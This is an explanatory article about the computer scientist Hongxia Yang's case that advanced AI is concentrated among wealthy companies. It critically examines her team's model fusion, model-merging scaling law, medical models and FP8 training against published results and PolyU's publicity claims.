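# Hongxia Yang on access to AI for universities, smaller companies and smaller economies

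## Who Hongxia Yang is and what she says about the concentration of AI

Hongxia Yang (杨红霞) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. She led work on such models at Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, and joined the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) in July 2024. Since then she has argued that too few organisations can build advanced AI, because only a few rich companies have the necessary computing power and data. She proposes that universities, hospitals and smaller companies train their own small models and then combine them into larger ones.

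### Career

Yang has a doctorate in statistics from Duke University. Her university page lists research posts at IBM and Yahoo, and says she was an AI scientist and director at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, and head of large language models at ByteDance US. She founded the teams that built general-purpose models at Alibaba and ByteDance, according to PolyU's *Powering the last mile of GenAI*. At Alibaba she worked on M6, a model for both images and text. When PolyU announced her appointment in September 2024, it said M6 had ten trillion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

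In *China's top AI scientist Yang Hongxia joins Hong Kong Polytechnic University*, Wency Chen connected the move with the Hong Kong government's wish to turn the city into a technology hub through its universities. Yang is now chair professor of generative AI and executive director of the PolyU Academy for Artificial Intelligence, which she helped set up in 2025. Public money pays for much of her research, including HK$62.6 million (about US$8 million) for Collaborative Generative AI, or Co-GenAI, her project on low-cost training and combining models. She also founded InfiX.ai, a start-up that investors valued at US$250 million after its first funding round.

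When Yang criticises the concentration of AI, she is also making the case for her own research programme and company, though that does not make her wrong. Much of the public record of her views comes from PolyU's publicity or reporters' paraphrases, and some of the strongest phrases in it are not hers.

### What training a large model takes

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. This stage gives the model its general command of language and knowledge of the world, and it uses the most compute, or processing power. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for solving tasks, until it behaves as they want.

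Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and engineers measure it in GPU hours, one GPU running for one hour. PolyU (2025) estimated that training a large model from scratch takes one to two million GPU hours. A cluster of 2,000 GPUs would need about three weeks to supply one million. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeated the estimate in its report on the same announcement and added that such a run takes 128 to 256 GPUs for two to four weeks. These figures are inconsistent, because even 256 GPUs running nonstop for a month would supply only about 184,000 GPU hours and would need more than five months to reach a million.

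Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter". That money will pay for serving customers as well as for training. By comparison, two million GPU hours at an assumed price of two dollars each would cost $4 million, which a medium-sized company could find and a large research grant might just cover. The barrier Yang describes is therefore much lower for building one respectable model than for competing with the leading laboratories, which also requires paying for far larger runs, failed experiments and whole data centres. Her general statements seldom distinguish between these two goals.

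### From disparities to a "game for the rich"

Within weeks of arriving in Hong Kong, Yang publicly criticised the unequal distribution of AI resources. She did so in an August 2024 interview with the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Chen, in *PolyU's top AI scientist Yang Hongxia seeks to revolutionise LLM development*, quoted her as crediting OpenAI with leading rapid advances but objecting that "this progress comes with significant disparities in resource allocation". She was referring chiefly to hardware. In Chen's paraphrase, developers relied on advanced and expensive GPUs in data centres, which gave big technology companies and well-funded start-ups a major advantage. A month later PolyU, in its own words rather than Yang's, described an "elitist barrier to entry" that shut out many universities.

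In a 2025 article summarising Yang's views, PolyU used a stronger term, "de facto monopoly". The wording is again PolyU's, as is the reason given, the price of GPUs, which only a few technology companies can afford. "Monopoly" is a loose word for what PolyU describes, a cost of entry high enough to keep the number of builders small. Several companies in the United States and China compete to build the best models, and the same article opens with DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose low-cost model had surprised the industry that January. DeepSeek's success encouraged Yang, who valued it above all because the company had let others download its model and build on it. At a PolyU forum that spring, PolyU reported, she presented Co-GenAI as a way to make AI less dependent on massive centralised computing.

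At a PolyU press briefing on her team's results in October 2025, Yang called training AI models "a game for the rich" because of the computing resources it demands, The Standard reported. She said she hoped to use open-source technology "to help those who couldn't build their own models". PolyU's announcement listed three obstacles to progress: few organisations can pay for training, which excludes most academics; privacy and copyright keep specialist data inside institutions; and a finished model cannot take in new knowledge without expensive retraining.

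She has continued to use the phrase. In January 2026 she told Croucher News, published by a Hong Kong science foundation, that the race to build ever larger models was a "rich people's game", as quoted in PolyU's *Spotlight on Innovation* (2026). On 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, she told a Chinese news outlet that centralised models were in essence "有钱人的游戏", a game for people with money. Sina reposted the item as *学者点破：现在的大模型只是“大厂的游戏”* (2026), a headline that instead calls the models a game for big companies. In a keynote speech to a forum on women in AI at the same conference, according to PolyU's *Championing AI equity*, she insisted that the most advanced AI must not remain "a game for tech giants and the wealthy", and that organisations, countries and individuals should master "their own data, their own models, and their own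 AI".

### From processors to data

Data was already part of Yang's argument in February 2025, when the South China Morning Post interviewed her again in a piece reprinted as The Star's *AI's new frontier* (2025). She said that general models fell short in fields such as manufacturing and biochemistry because the relevant data "cannot be crawled from the general web". She still mentioned limited access to GPUs, but as one of several difficulties. By November 2025 she was describing specialist data as something outsiders have that the leading companies lack. She told PolyU's magazine that experts in a field hold good data "which the major AI players such as OpenAI will not find on the ...".

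On 14 September 2026, Yang and Christopher Chao, PolyU's senior vice president for research, published *警惕美國藉AI「蒸餾」實施科技霸權* (Yang, 2026), an opinion article in the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po. They were responding to American agencies that had accused six Chinese companies of training models on the answers of American models. Chao and Yang grant that a closed model, which customers can use only through its owner's service, makes commercial sense and simplifies safety management. But they object that a few companies may come to control the models, the compute, the access and the rules of use all at once, and so gain a great deal of power over how others may use the technology. They direct this objection at American companies and name Anthropic. Alibaba, Yang's former employer and a supporter of her research, is among the six accused companies.

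Two days later, speaking for herself at the Phoenix Bay Area Finance Forum in Guangzhou, Yang widened the criticism. She described Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao as centralised, like ChatGPT. She had built models at both Alibaba and ByteDance. In remarks quoted in ifeng's *香港AI专家警告：数据若被几家公司掌握，极其恐怖* (2026), she said that a very rich country or company might concentrate computing power to a degree, but that putting all the world's data in one place was unrealistic. She said she would find it "极其恐怖" (extremely frightening) if a few companies came to hold the data of every business and individual.

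The two arguments in these remarks conflict, because the frightening outcome cannot fully happen if nobody can gather all the world's data. They are consistent only on a weaker reading, in which a few companies gain access to most of the data that matters, perhaps because customers send it to them in ordinary use, but do not pool it to train one model. That is plausible, but it depends as much on contracts and privacy law as on how anyone trains a model. Yang offered the warning as her own judgement.

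Her emphasis may have moved because the hardware argument had become harder to make on its own. DeepSeek had shown that a newcomer could train with less compute, and Yang's team also advertises large savings. As training gets cheaper, the price of GPUs explains less about who is left out, but cheaper chips don't give a general model access to a hospital's records. She still argues from cost too, as the July remarks show. Her most recent press coverage is about business. The latest item on PolyU's list, from Headline Daily on 5 October 2026, has a headline about her belief that Hong Kong can produce a "giant" AI company.

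### What she means by decentralised training

Yang's alternative has been called "model-over-models" since the August 2024 interview. An organisation starts with a fairly small model, often an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. It continues the pre-training on its own material, such as patient records or engineering documents, on machines it controls, and then does whatever post-training the work requires. This produces a domain-specific model, built for one field, and other organisations do the same in theirs. Researchers then combine the finished models by model fusion, a family of methods for transferring what several models have learned into a single model. The organisations share their models but keep their data, or in PolyU's slogan, "co-build models, keep data local". Yang has compared the combined model to a student who learns from textbooks (the domain-specific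 models), whereas an ordinary large model has to learn from the raw data.

Engineers often use "decentralised training" to mean training one model across many linked sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites keep exchanging corrections over a network so that the copies stay synchronised. Yang uses the term for sites that train different models, each on its own timetable, and don't need to exchange anything until they have finished. These sites can therefore use mixed and modest hardware, whereas conventional training from scratch needs a large cluster of identical high-end GPUs. She has suggested using computing centres at Cyberport and the Science Park in Hong Kong and at Zhejiang Lab on the mainland.

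The drawback of this independence is that the models do not learn from one another during training, so the quality of the fused model depends on how much of each model's knowledge survives the fusion. The scheme also needs good models to start from. In 2025 Yang's team combined models including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-4, and both companies have the kind of resources whose concentration she criticises.

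### Mainframes, supercomputers and personal computers

Yang told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in October 2025 that she still believed in centralised training. In her view, both paths are right, with centralised training bringing the breakthroughs and decentralised training bringing wide use. This limits her claim considerably, because it leaves the leading laboratories in charge of the frontier. She asks only that others be able to build something of their own from what those laboratories discover.

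She made the same division a month later by comparing AI to earlier computing. *Hong Kong PolyU's top AI expert Yang Hongxia* (The Star, 2025), also reprinted from the South China Morning Post, paraphrases her as expecting people and businesses to own models much as they came to own personal computers and smartphones, while centralised development continued, like supercomputers in national laboratories. She expected smaller companies in particular to have domain-specific models within five years, to complement the commercial ones.

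In the Croucher interview of January 2026, as PolyU summarises it, Yang changed her comparison and likened today's centralised laboratories to the age of mainframes, the large shared machines that came before personal devices. Supercomputers still do work that no personal computer can, but personal computers took over much of what mainframes once did. The new comparison therefore suggests that small AI will largely displace big AI, rather than exist alongside it as the earlier one implied. Her Guangzhou speech also leaned towards displacement. In ifeng's paraphrase, she predicted that the large models of the future would certainly be a collective intelligence, unlike today's highly centralised ones. That is hard to reconcile with what she told 36Kr eleven months earlier, unless she means that the centralised laboratories will survive as suppliers to everyone else.

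Millions of people came to own personal computers, while a handful of companies went on making the processors and operating systems. If domain-specific models spread in the same way, built on open-weight models from Alibaba or Microsoft, many more organisations will have their own AI model, but the first and most expensive stage of training could remain as concentrated as it is today.

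## How universities could build on existing models

PolyU begins its case for Yang's research with the cost to universities of training AI models. In October 2025 it described academia worldwide as "effectively" shut out of developing frontier models, the most capable of their day. Yang had already made this point in November 2024, when she told Guangzhou Daily that training a large model often took thousands of high-end GPUs, "far beyond the reach of universities and startups", according to a summary on the same PolyU news page as *Small Team, Big Breakthrough* (2025). The abstract of her keynote a month later, Yang (2024), *Collaboration and Evolution of Foundation and Specialized Models*, said a "GPU resource monopoly" confined work on pre-training to a few researchers.

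### Academic compute and the leading models

This is close to true of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations. Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, universities working alone made one, and five came from joint projects. PolyU has one model on the list.

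*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, by the American researchers Allen and Taufer (2026), cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs would take more than 28 years to provide the one million GPU hours that PolyU gives as its lower estimate for a large model.

Universities that cannot build frontier models can still do AI research, since most published work needs far less computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) counted the GPUs reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences and found nine or more in only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number. More computing power does seem to help, though. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more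 processing power tended to produce more cited work, while the number of GPUs mattered less.

Access to computing is also unequal among universities. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national computers in the United States between 2014 and 2023. A way to improve models with little computing power would therefore matter most to universities without a large cluster or the staff to apply for time on one, which the term "global academia" tends to make easy to overlook.

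### How one model learns from several

Yang's team has published two such methods, InfiFusion and its extension InfiGFusion. Both rely on distillation, training one model to imitate the outputs of another. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. These provide more information than the chosen token alone because they also show how likely the alternatives were.

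Comparing two models' scores is easy only if they share a vocabulary, and models from different companies usually don't. PolyU gives the example of a Chinese idiom that the source models each split into tokens quite differently, so token number 500 in one model has no counterpart in another.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InfiFusion*, avoid this problem by sorting the models' scores. They give a source model and the model learning from it, called the pivot, the same question and reference answer. At each position they keep only each model's ten highest scores (logits), which cover nearly all the probability, and rescale both sets to the same average and spread. They then compare the pivot's highest score with the source's highest, second with second and so on, and add up the differences. Training adjusts the pivot to reduce this total, summed over all the sources. It gives equal weight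 to ordinary fine-tuning, in which the pivot learns to predict the reference answer.

Sorting discards the identity of the tokens. Suppose a source gives "benign" a probability of 90% and "malignant" 10%, while the pivot gives "benign" 10% and "malignant" 90%. After sorting, both lists are 90%, 10%, so the measured difference is zero. The pivot can learn from the source how much probability to put on its top choice and how to distribute the rest, but it has to learn which word is right from the reference answers.

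*InfiGFusion* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover some of the lost structure. It draws a graph for each model in which the points are tokens and the links measure how strongly two tokens' scores rise together over an answer. Comparing two such graphs exactly takes a number of steps that grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is impractical for a vocabulary of 100,000. The method instead reduces each token to the average strength of its links, sorts those averages and compares the two lists. In a test on artificial data with 3,000 points, this shortcut took a quarter of a second, against 53 seconds for the exact method, but its answer was off by 39% on average. The case for using it therefore depends on whether the fused model improves.

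### What the fused models scored

Both experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, as the pivot. The three source models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Alibaba's version for programming, and Mistral-Small-24B from the French company Mistral. For InfiFusion, the team trained on 144,000 questions and answers for 20 hours on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, or 160 GPU hours. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning, reading and following instructions.

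| Model | Role | InfiFusion experiment | InfiGFusion experiment | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | pivot | 75.08 | 79.54 | about 1.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | source | 75.09 | 77.94 | about 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | source | 75.65 | 80.97 | about 1.8 million |
| Mistral-Small-24B | source | 77.39 | 79.95 | about 1.6 million |
| Phi-4 with fine-tuning only | comparison | 77.96 | 81.36 | 145 and 120 |
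| InfiFusion | fused | 79.92 | 82.20 | 160 |
| InfiGFusion | fused | – | 83.85 | 195 |

The unmodified Phi-4 scored more than four points higher in the second experiment than in the first, so scores can only be compared within a column. PolyU has sometimes mixed the two experiments in its publicity. In January 2026 it said that a fusion taking around 160 GPU hours achieved average scores in the mid-80s, but InfiGFusion, the method that came closest to those scores, took 195 GPU hours.

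PolyU's *Fusing small domain-specific models into a single powerful one* says that InfiFusion beats "other state-of-the-art models" such as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Phi-4. Both were used to build InfiFusion, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a source model and Phi-4 as the pivot. The experiment shows that a combined model can beat each of the models that went into it, but the team did not compare it with the leading models of the time. The experiment therefore cannot support Yang's September 2024 statement, quoted by PolyU, that combined small models can outperform the most advanced ones in specific fields.

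Much of the improvement came from fine-tuning. In the first experiment, fine-tuning on the new questions and answers alone raised Phi-4's score by 2.88 points, and learning from the other three models added 1.96. In the second, fine-tuning added 1.82 points and InfiGFusion added another 2.49. The mathematics answers in the second training set came from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so the training also drew on a fifth, much larger model.

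The best evidence that knowledge passes from one model to another comes from the individual tasks. Wang and colleagues report that Phi-4 scored 33 on a test of judgements about cause and effect. Fine-tuning raised its score only to 36, but InfiGFusion reached 70, compared with Mistral's 69. On multi-step arithmetic, the pivot rose from 64 to 99.6, compared with Qwen's 96.4. On both tests, the pivot slightly outscored the best source model.

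Two limitations matter for Yang's wider plan. Yan and colleagues warn that a source model should not lag too far behind the pivot model, and a small university's specialist model might well do so on everything outside its specialism. InfiGFusion also helps little when an answer depends on recalling a fact, and it cannot settle disagreements between sources about facts. This matters because facts that general models lack are a large part of what a specialist model is supposed to contribute.

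### What 160 GPU hours pays for

The 160 GPU hours are between 0.008% and 0.016% of the one to two million needed for training from scratch, which PolyU describes as a saving of over 99.9%. At the two dollars an hour assumed earlier, the run would cost $320. A researcher with four H800s could finish it in under two days if the GPUs had enough memory.

But the two figures cover different work, and fusion doesn't replace pre-training. By the team's estimates, companies had already used about 6.2 million GPU hours to train the four models, or somewhat less if the two Qwen models shared part of their training. Fusion added about 0.003% to that. The 160 hours also cover only one successful run. According to PolyU, the team tried more than 20 ways of measuring the difference between models, though even if each had taken a full run, the total would be only about 3,200 hours.

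For a university that can already download Phi-4, the realistic alternative to fusion is to fine-tune the model, which took 145 hours. Fusion took 15 hours more and gained about two points. That gain is worth the extra time, but it is a much smaller claim than 99.9%. PolyU's most recent figure is also more modest. It said in 2026 that Yang's methods as a whole, including training in low-precision numbers, cut costs to less than half those of conventional training.

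### The Model Merging Scaling Law

Four models are also far fewer than Yang originally planned. Chen described the plan in 2024 as training small models across thousands of domains, and Yang referred to hundreds in her keynote abstract that December. The team's evidence on larger numbers concerns model merging, a simpler technique that needs no further training. It starts with several experts, all fine-tuned from the same base model. Merging subtracts the base's parameters from each expert's to find what fine-tuning changed, then averages these changes across the experts and adds the result to the base.

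Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, did this with seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each size they trained nine experts, five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. They merged these in different combinations by four standard recipes, which gave 10,866 models, and measured each model's loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The average loss closely followed this formula:

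E[L] = L* + B / N^β + A₀ / (N^γ × (k + b))

Here N is the number of parameters in the base model and k is the number of experts merged. The other symbols on the right are constants fitted to the measurements. The first two terms give the minimum loss, which depends on the size of the base model and stays the same however many experts are merged. The last term shrinks roughly as 1/k as experts are added.

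Each expert's parameter changes consist of an average part shared by the whole group and a deviation of its own. Averaging k experts keeps the shared part and reduces the variance of the deviations to 1/k of its original value. For small parameter changes, the extra loss is proportional to that variance, so it also falls as 1/k. The team derives this mathematically, but gets the dependence on model size by fitting the data.

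Merging six of the nine experts was enough to get 90% of the measured improvement. The size of the base model mattered at least as much. With all nine experts merged, the average loss fell from 0.739 for the smallest base model to 0.430 for the one with 32 billion parameters.

### From nine models to thousands

If the removable loss falls exactly as 1/k, ten experts remove 90% of what a single expert leaves, and the next 990 together remove less than 10%. This weakens the case for a plan with thousands of domains. The measured curves are smooth and flatten early, which also conflicts with Yang's statement, in the February 2025 interview that The Star reprinted, that with enough domain-specific models "we expect to see emerging capabilities".

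Averaging also dilutes whatever sets one specialist model apart from the rest. In a merger of 1,000 experts with equal weights, each contributes only a thousandth of its changes, so a model trained on a rare cancer would have very little effect on the merged model.

Yang could reply that the law describes randomly chosen experts with equal weights, whereas her 2024 abstract proposed ranking the models and using the best ones. The mathematical result does not cover learned or unequal weights. The tests also used a fixed set of subjects, so they could not measure what an expert in a new field would add. The team extended the pool to 16 domains, including medicine and Japanese, and found the same curve, but 16 domains are too few to safely predict what would happen with thousands.

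The law applies to experts that share a base and are combined by arithmetic on their parameters. It does not cover InfiFusion, which trains a pivot on the outputs of unlike models, though it might describe the last step of one variant, which merges three trained copies of the pivot. Wang and colleagues class InfiGFusion as a different approach because it needs data and additional training. Yet PolyU presented the law as the first theoretical validation of "model fusion" in general. The law was measured on constrained merging, in which the models have the same base and size. In an earlier PolyU article, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, the team had promoted "unconstrained" merging because it did not have that requirement.

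InfiFusion's own results level off even sooner. The fused model averaged 79.61 with Mistral as its only source and 79.92 with all three sources. Adding just one of the Qwen models to Mistral lowered the average slightly.

The paper gives no good reason to accept PolyU's further claim that the law suggests "another viable pathway to artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its loss figures measure how well the models predict solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and benchmark scores, which the law is not meant to predict, levelled off after about three experts. More fundamentally, the formula includes a minimum loss that only a bigger base model can lower, and bigger base models come from the organisations that can afford to pre-train them.

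### If companies stopped releasing their models

Both techniques therefore depend on other people's open-weight models. InfiFusion needs the internal values from just before a source model's final layer, and companies that offer their models only as online services do not release these values. Such services are already the most common form of release. Stanford HAI counted 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available through a programming interface, and unrestricted open weights came second.

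If the releases stopped, universities could still use and combine the models they had already downloaded. But those base models would become outdated, which, according to the team's own law, would limit everything built on them. Researchers could still train on the written answers of closed models, as the team did with DeepSeek-R1's, though American agencies have accused Chinese companies over this practice.

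The other option is for universities and public bodies to pay for pre-training themselves. A group of them could share the cost, which might be about $4 million for one large model. Capable models can come from outside the big companies. OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the model's data.

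Universities could also pool their GPUs and train one model across distant sites, which is what decentralised training usually means. Five hundred researchers with four GPUs each could in principle supply a million GPU hours in three weeks, but their machines differ, other people need them, and the sites would lose time exchanging corrections. The start-up Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that the approach can work by training INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. Pooling is much harder to organise than fusion, which needs one server for a day, but it would produce a base model that no company could withhold.

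## How hospitals and smaller companies could train their own models

Yang's argument for universities is based on the price of computing, while her argument for hospitals and companies is based on their private records, which they cannot hand over to the leading AI companies. According to Yang, a model acquires knowledge only during pre-training, so a model not trained on these records lacks the knowledge in them. Her scheme therefore begins with continual pre-training on each organisation's own premises, and the models are fused afterwards.

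She compares pre-training to a medical degree and post-training to an internship. Interns learn to question patients and write up cases, but they rely on knowledge from their degree. In November 2025 The Star reported Yang putting this more bluntly, saying that because open-source models lack an industry's data, companies could use them only for "inference", meaning to answer questions, and would get many false answers. As reported, that is too strong, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, as her own team does with Alibaba's.

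Others have independently reached her starting point. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, argue that strict data protection rules make online AI services impractical in medicine and favour smaller models that run on a hospital's own machines. Singapore is adapting existing models to its own clinical data and guidelines because most medical models were trained on data from Western patients, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026). This is a national programme, however, rather than one model per hospital. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* reported in October 2026 that more hospitals in China are developing their own language models.

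### Whether a model can learn facts after pre-training

Pre-training and fine-tuning change the same parameters in much the same way, so a model can also learn facts during fine-tuning. The difference is that pre-training covers far more text and usually presents a fact in many wordings, which helps the model use it to answer unfamiliar questions.

Continual pre-training adds knowledge. Doll and colleagues used a classifier to pick 7.3 million medical documents, about 5.1 billion words, from a large collection of German web pages. They trained three open-weight models on this text, going through it twice. The extra training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so they merged each model with its original version. On four sets of medical questions in German, the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 59.1% to 64.9% after the training and to 65.3% after merging. The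 specialised models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

Post-training can achieve more than Yang's argument allows for, and some of the evidence comes from her own team. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with a general Alibaba model of four billion parameters and used no continual pre-training. For each medical conversation in the training data, a language model wrote a checklist of what a good reply should contain, such as a question about missing symptoms. A second language model scored the Alibaba model's replies against the checklist, adding points for good conduct and subtracting them for unsafe advice, and reinforcement learning trained the Alibaba model to earn higher scores. On HealthBench-Hard, OpenAI's set of 1,000 difficult consultations, its score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 with about 2,000 training conversations and to 37.3 with 28,000.

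The detailed scores fit the internship comparison fairly well. Completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and the handling of emergencies from 9.3 to 51.6, but accuracy rose only from 24.1 to 38.1. The model mainly learned how to conduct a consultation. The checklists were also modelled on those in the easier part of the same benchmark, which probably helped the scores. Even so, the paper, whose senior author is Yang, opens with the observation that progress is "increasingly coming from post-training", which is hard to reconcile with a plan for hospitals centred on continual pre-training.

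A hospital can also keep its facts in documents outside the model. In document retrieval, software searches the hospital's files for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Staff can correct a document and get the corrected answer the same day, without retraining the model. They can see which document an answer came from, and the hospital can limit each doctor's searches to the patients whose records that doctor may see. For drug lists, guidelines or one patient's history, retrieval usually makes more sense than training the model on them.

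Yang's best reply is that some expertise is not contained in any single document. A doctor who has seen thousands of scans recognises patterns that nobody has written down. Training a model on hospital records might teach it to see those patterns, but retrieving ten old reports will not. Testing this would require giving the same records to two copies of a model, one that trains on them and one that searches them. Neither Doll and colleagues nor Yang's team made that comparison in their medical experiments.

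### Small medical models against large general ones

Yang's view that small specialised models can outperform general ones had good support in 2023. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, specialised in clinical text, substantially outperformed much larger general models that received only instructions and a few examples. General models have improved greatly since then. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) compared small specialised models with small general ones and found that the general ones tended to do better, particularly at answering questions.

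Size also mattered more than specialisation in the German experiment. The specialised 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.3%, while a general 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral scored 71.9% without any medical training. Continual pre-training and merging raised the Mistral model's score to 74.9%.

Yang's team has tested continual pre-training in medicine. In *InfiMed-Foundation*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2025) continued training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5 billion tokens of medical images and text, mixed with 25 billion tokens of general material, and then fine-tuned it in three stages. They compared it with other models on seven sets of questions about medical images. The scores below are percentages, and the second column averages the scores on four sets that come from datasets the team also used in training.

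| Model | Kind | All seven | Four related to training | OmniMedVQA | MMMU (medical) | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general, closed | 70.0 | 65 | 76.4 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | general, closed | 58.2 | 55 | 66.5 | 74.1 | 45.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | general, open | 57.3 | 60 | 79.1 | 59.2 | 22.4 |
| Lingshu-7B | medical, open | 61.8 | 67 | 82.9 | 54.0 | 26.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | medical, open | 55.4 | 58 | 66.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 |
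| InfiMed-Foundation-4B | medical, open | 56.4 | 64 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 21.9 |

The small medical model nearly matches GPT-5 on the four familiar kinds of question and equals it on OmniMedVQA. It falls far behind on the two harder examinations, and it scores about as well on MedXpertQA as random guessing among five options would. It beats MedGemma-27B on average with less than a sixth of the parameters. But MedGemma is also a medical model, so that result is evidence that this team's recipe is better than Google's, and it is little evidence about specialised models in general.

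The same team did better still without continual pre-training. For *InfiMed* (2025), they trained a general 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 188,000 fine-tuning examples and 36,000 reinforcement learning examples. It averaged 59.2% on seven medical benchmarks, apparently the same ones, since InternVL3-8B averages 57.3% in both papers. The comparison isn't entirely fair to continual pre-training, because Alibaba's model could already interpret images, whereas Zhu and colleagues started from a text-only model and had to connect it to an image reader.

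Hospitals that cannot send records to an outside company may not be able to use GPT-5, so its better performance matters less to them. Their realistic alternative is a larger open-weight model on their own server, perhaps with document retrieval. A 24-billion-parameter model needs more memory than a four-billion-parameter one, but a large hospital could run it. Sellers of small specialised models have to beat that option, and in the German experiment the small model performed worse than the larger one.

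### What a small model costs to train

In February 2025 The Star reported that the team could train models of one to three billion parameters in under 6,000 GPU hours. The figure comes from *InfiR* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a 1-billion-parameter model on 940 billion tokens of code, mathematics and general text. The run took 90 hours on 64 Nvidia H800s, or 5,760 GPU hours, and would cost about $11,500 at the two dollars an hour assumed earlier. A 3-billion-parameter model would need roughly three times as long on the same data, so the reported figure looks too low for models of that size.

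Most hospitals would do something much smaller. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a 4-billion-parameter model and the 30 billion tokens that Zhu and colleagues used, that comes to

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁹) = 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 500 hours and cost $1,000 to rent. An eight-GPU server would finish in under three days. Even if several attempts failed, the processing would cost less than a good engineer's monthly salary.

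Other costs are harder to reduce. A hospital that keeps its records on site has to buy a server instead of renting GPUs by the hour. It also needs people who can clean the data. Zhu and colleagues worked with medical professionals to define five measures of quality, had OpenAI's o3 model rate 500 samples from each dataset, and discarded four datasets based on the ratings. Their data was public, but a hospital could not send confidential notes to OpenAI, so its doctors or a local model would have to rate the samples.

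### Training with eight-bit numbers

Yang's main technique for cutting the cost is FP8, an 8-bit number format. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which developers usually store in BF16, a 16-bit format. With half as many bits per number, the chip stores and moves less data and multiplies faster. In the version the team uses, one bit holds the sign, four set the scale and three hold the digits. That allows only eight values between 1 and 2, so 1.3 becomes 1.25, and numbers above 448 are too large to store.

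Software therefore rescales each group of numbers before storing it:

S = max(|X|) / V_max and Q(x) = round(x / S)

X is the group, V_max is the largest number the format can hold, and Q(x) is the stored version of a number x. If the largest number in a group is 896, S is 2 and the software halves every number in the group. One extreme value can therefore bring the small numbers in its group so close to zero that they lose detail. To limit this in the InfiR2 experiment, described in *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used many small groups, each with its own S. They made the groups smallest for the intermediate results that the model computes for each token, where extreme values are common. They also kept a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits, because thousands of tiny corrections would otherwise be lost to rounding.

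The team continued pre-training two Qwen2.5 models on 160 billion tokens from public sources. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in both FP8 and BF16, and the error curves were almost identical. After fine-tuning, the FP8 version scored within one point of the BF16 version on two mathematics tests and a coding test, and 2.5 points lower on graduate-level science questions. They did not repeat the full comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model, but when they only fine-tuned a model of that size, the final scores in the two formats differed by less than two points.

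With FP8, Wang and colleagues cut training time by 7% to 22% and peak memory by 5% to 14%, though in theory it could double the speed and halve the memory. They reached 22% only with passages of 8,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, the length they used in the actual training, training time fell by 7% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. The gains were smaller than in theory partly because converting the numbers takes time, and in three of the four set-ups the part of training in which the model makes its predictions became slower. PolyU's publicity gives only the best figure. A 13% saving on the $1,000 hospital run above would be $130.

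These savings also require chips with built-in support for FP8, such as Nvidia's Hopper generation. Yang has said she wants experts to train on entry-level GPUs and less advanced domestic chips, many of which would gain nothing from FP8.

### From 22% to "less than half"

In its report on the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, PolyU said that Yang's methods cut training costs to "less than half". That figure covers FP8, the even smaller FP4 format and model fusion together. FP8 alone leaves between 78% and 93% of the original training time, so FP4 and model fusion would have to cut the remainder by 36% to 46% to get below half.

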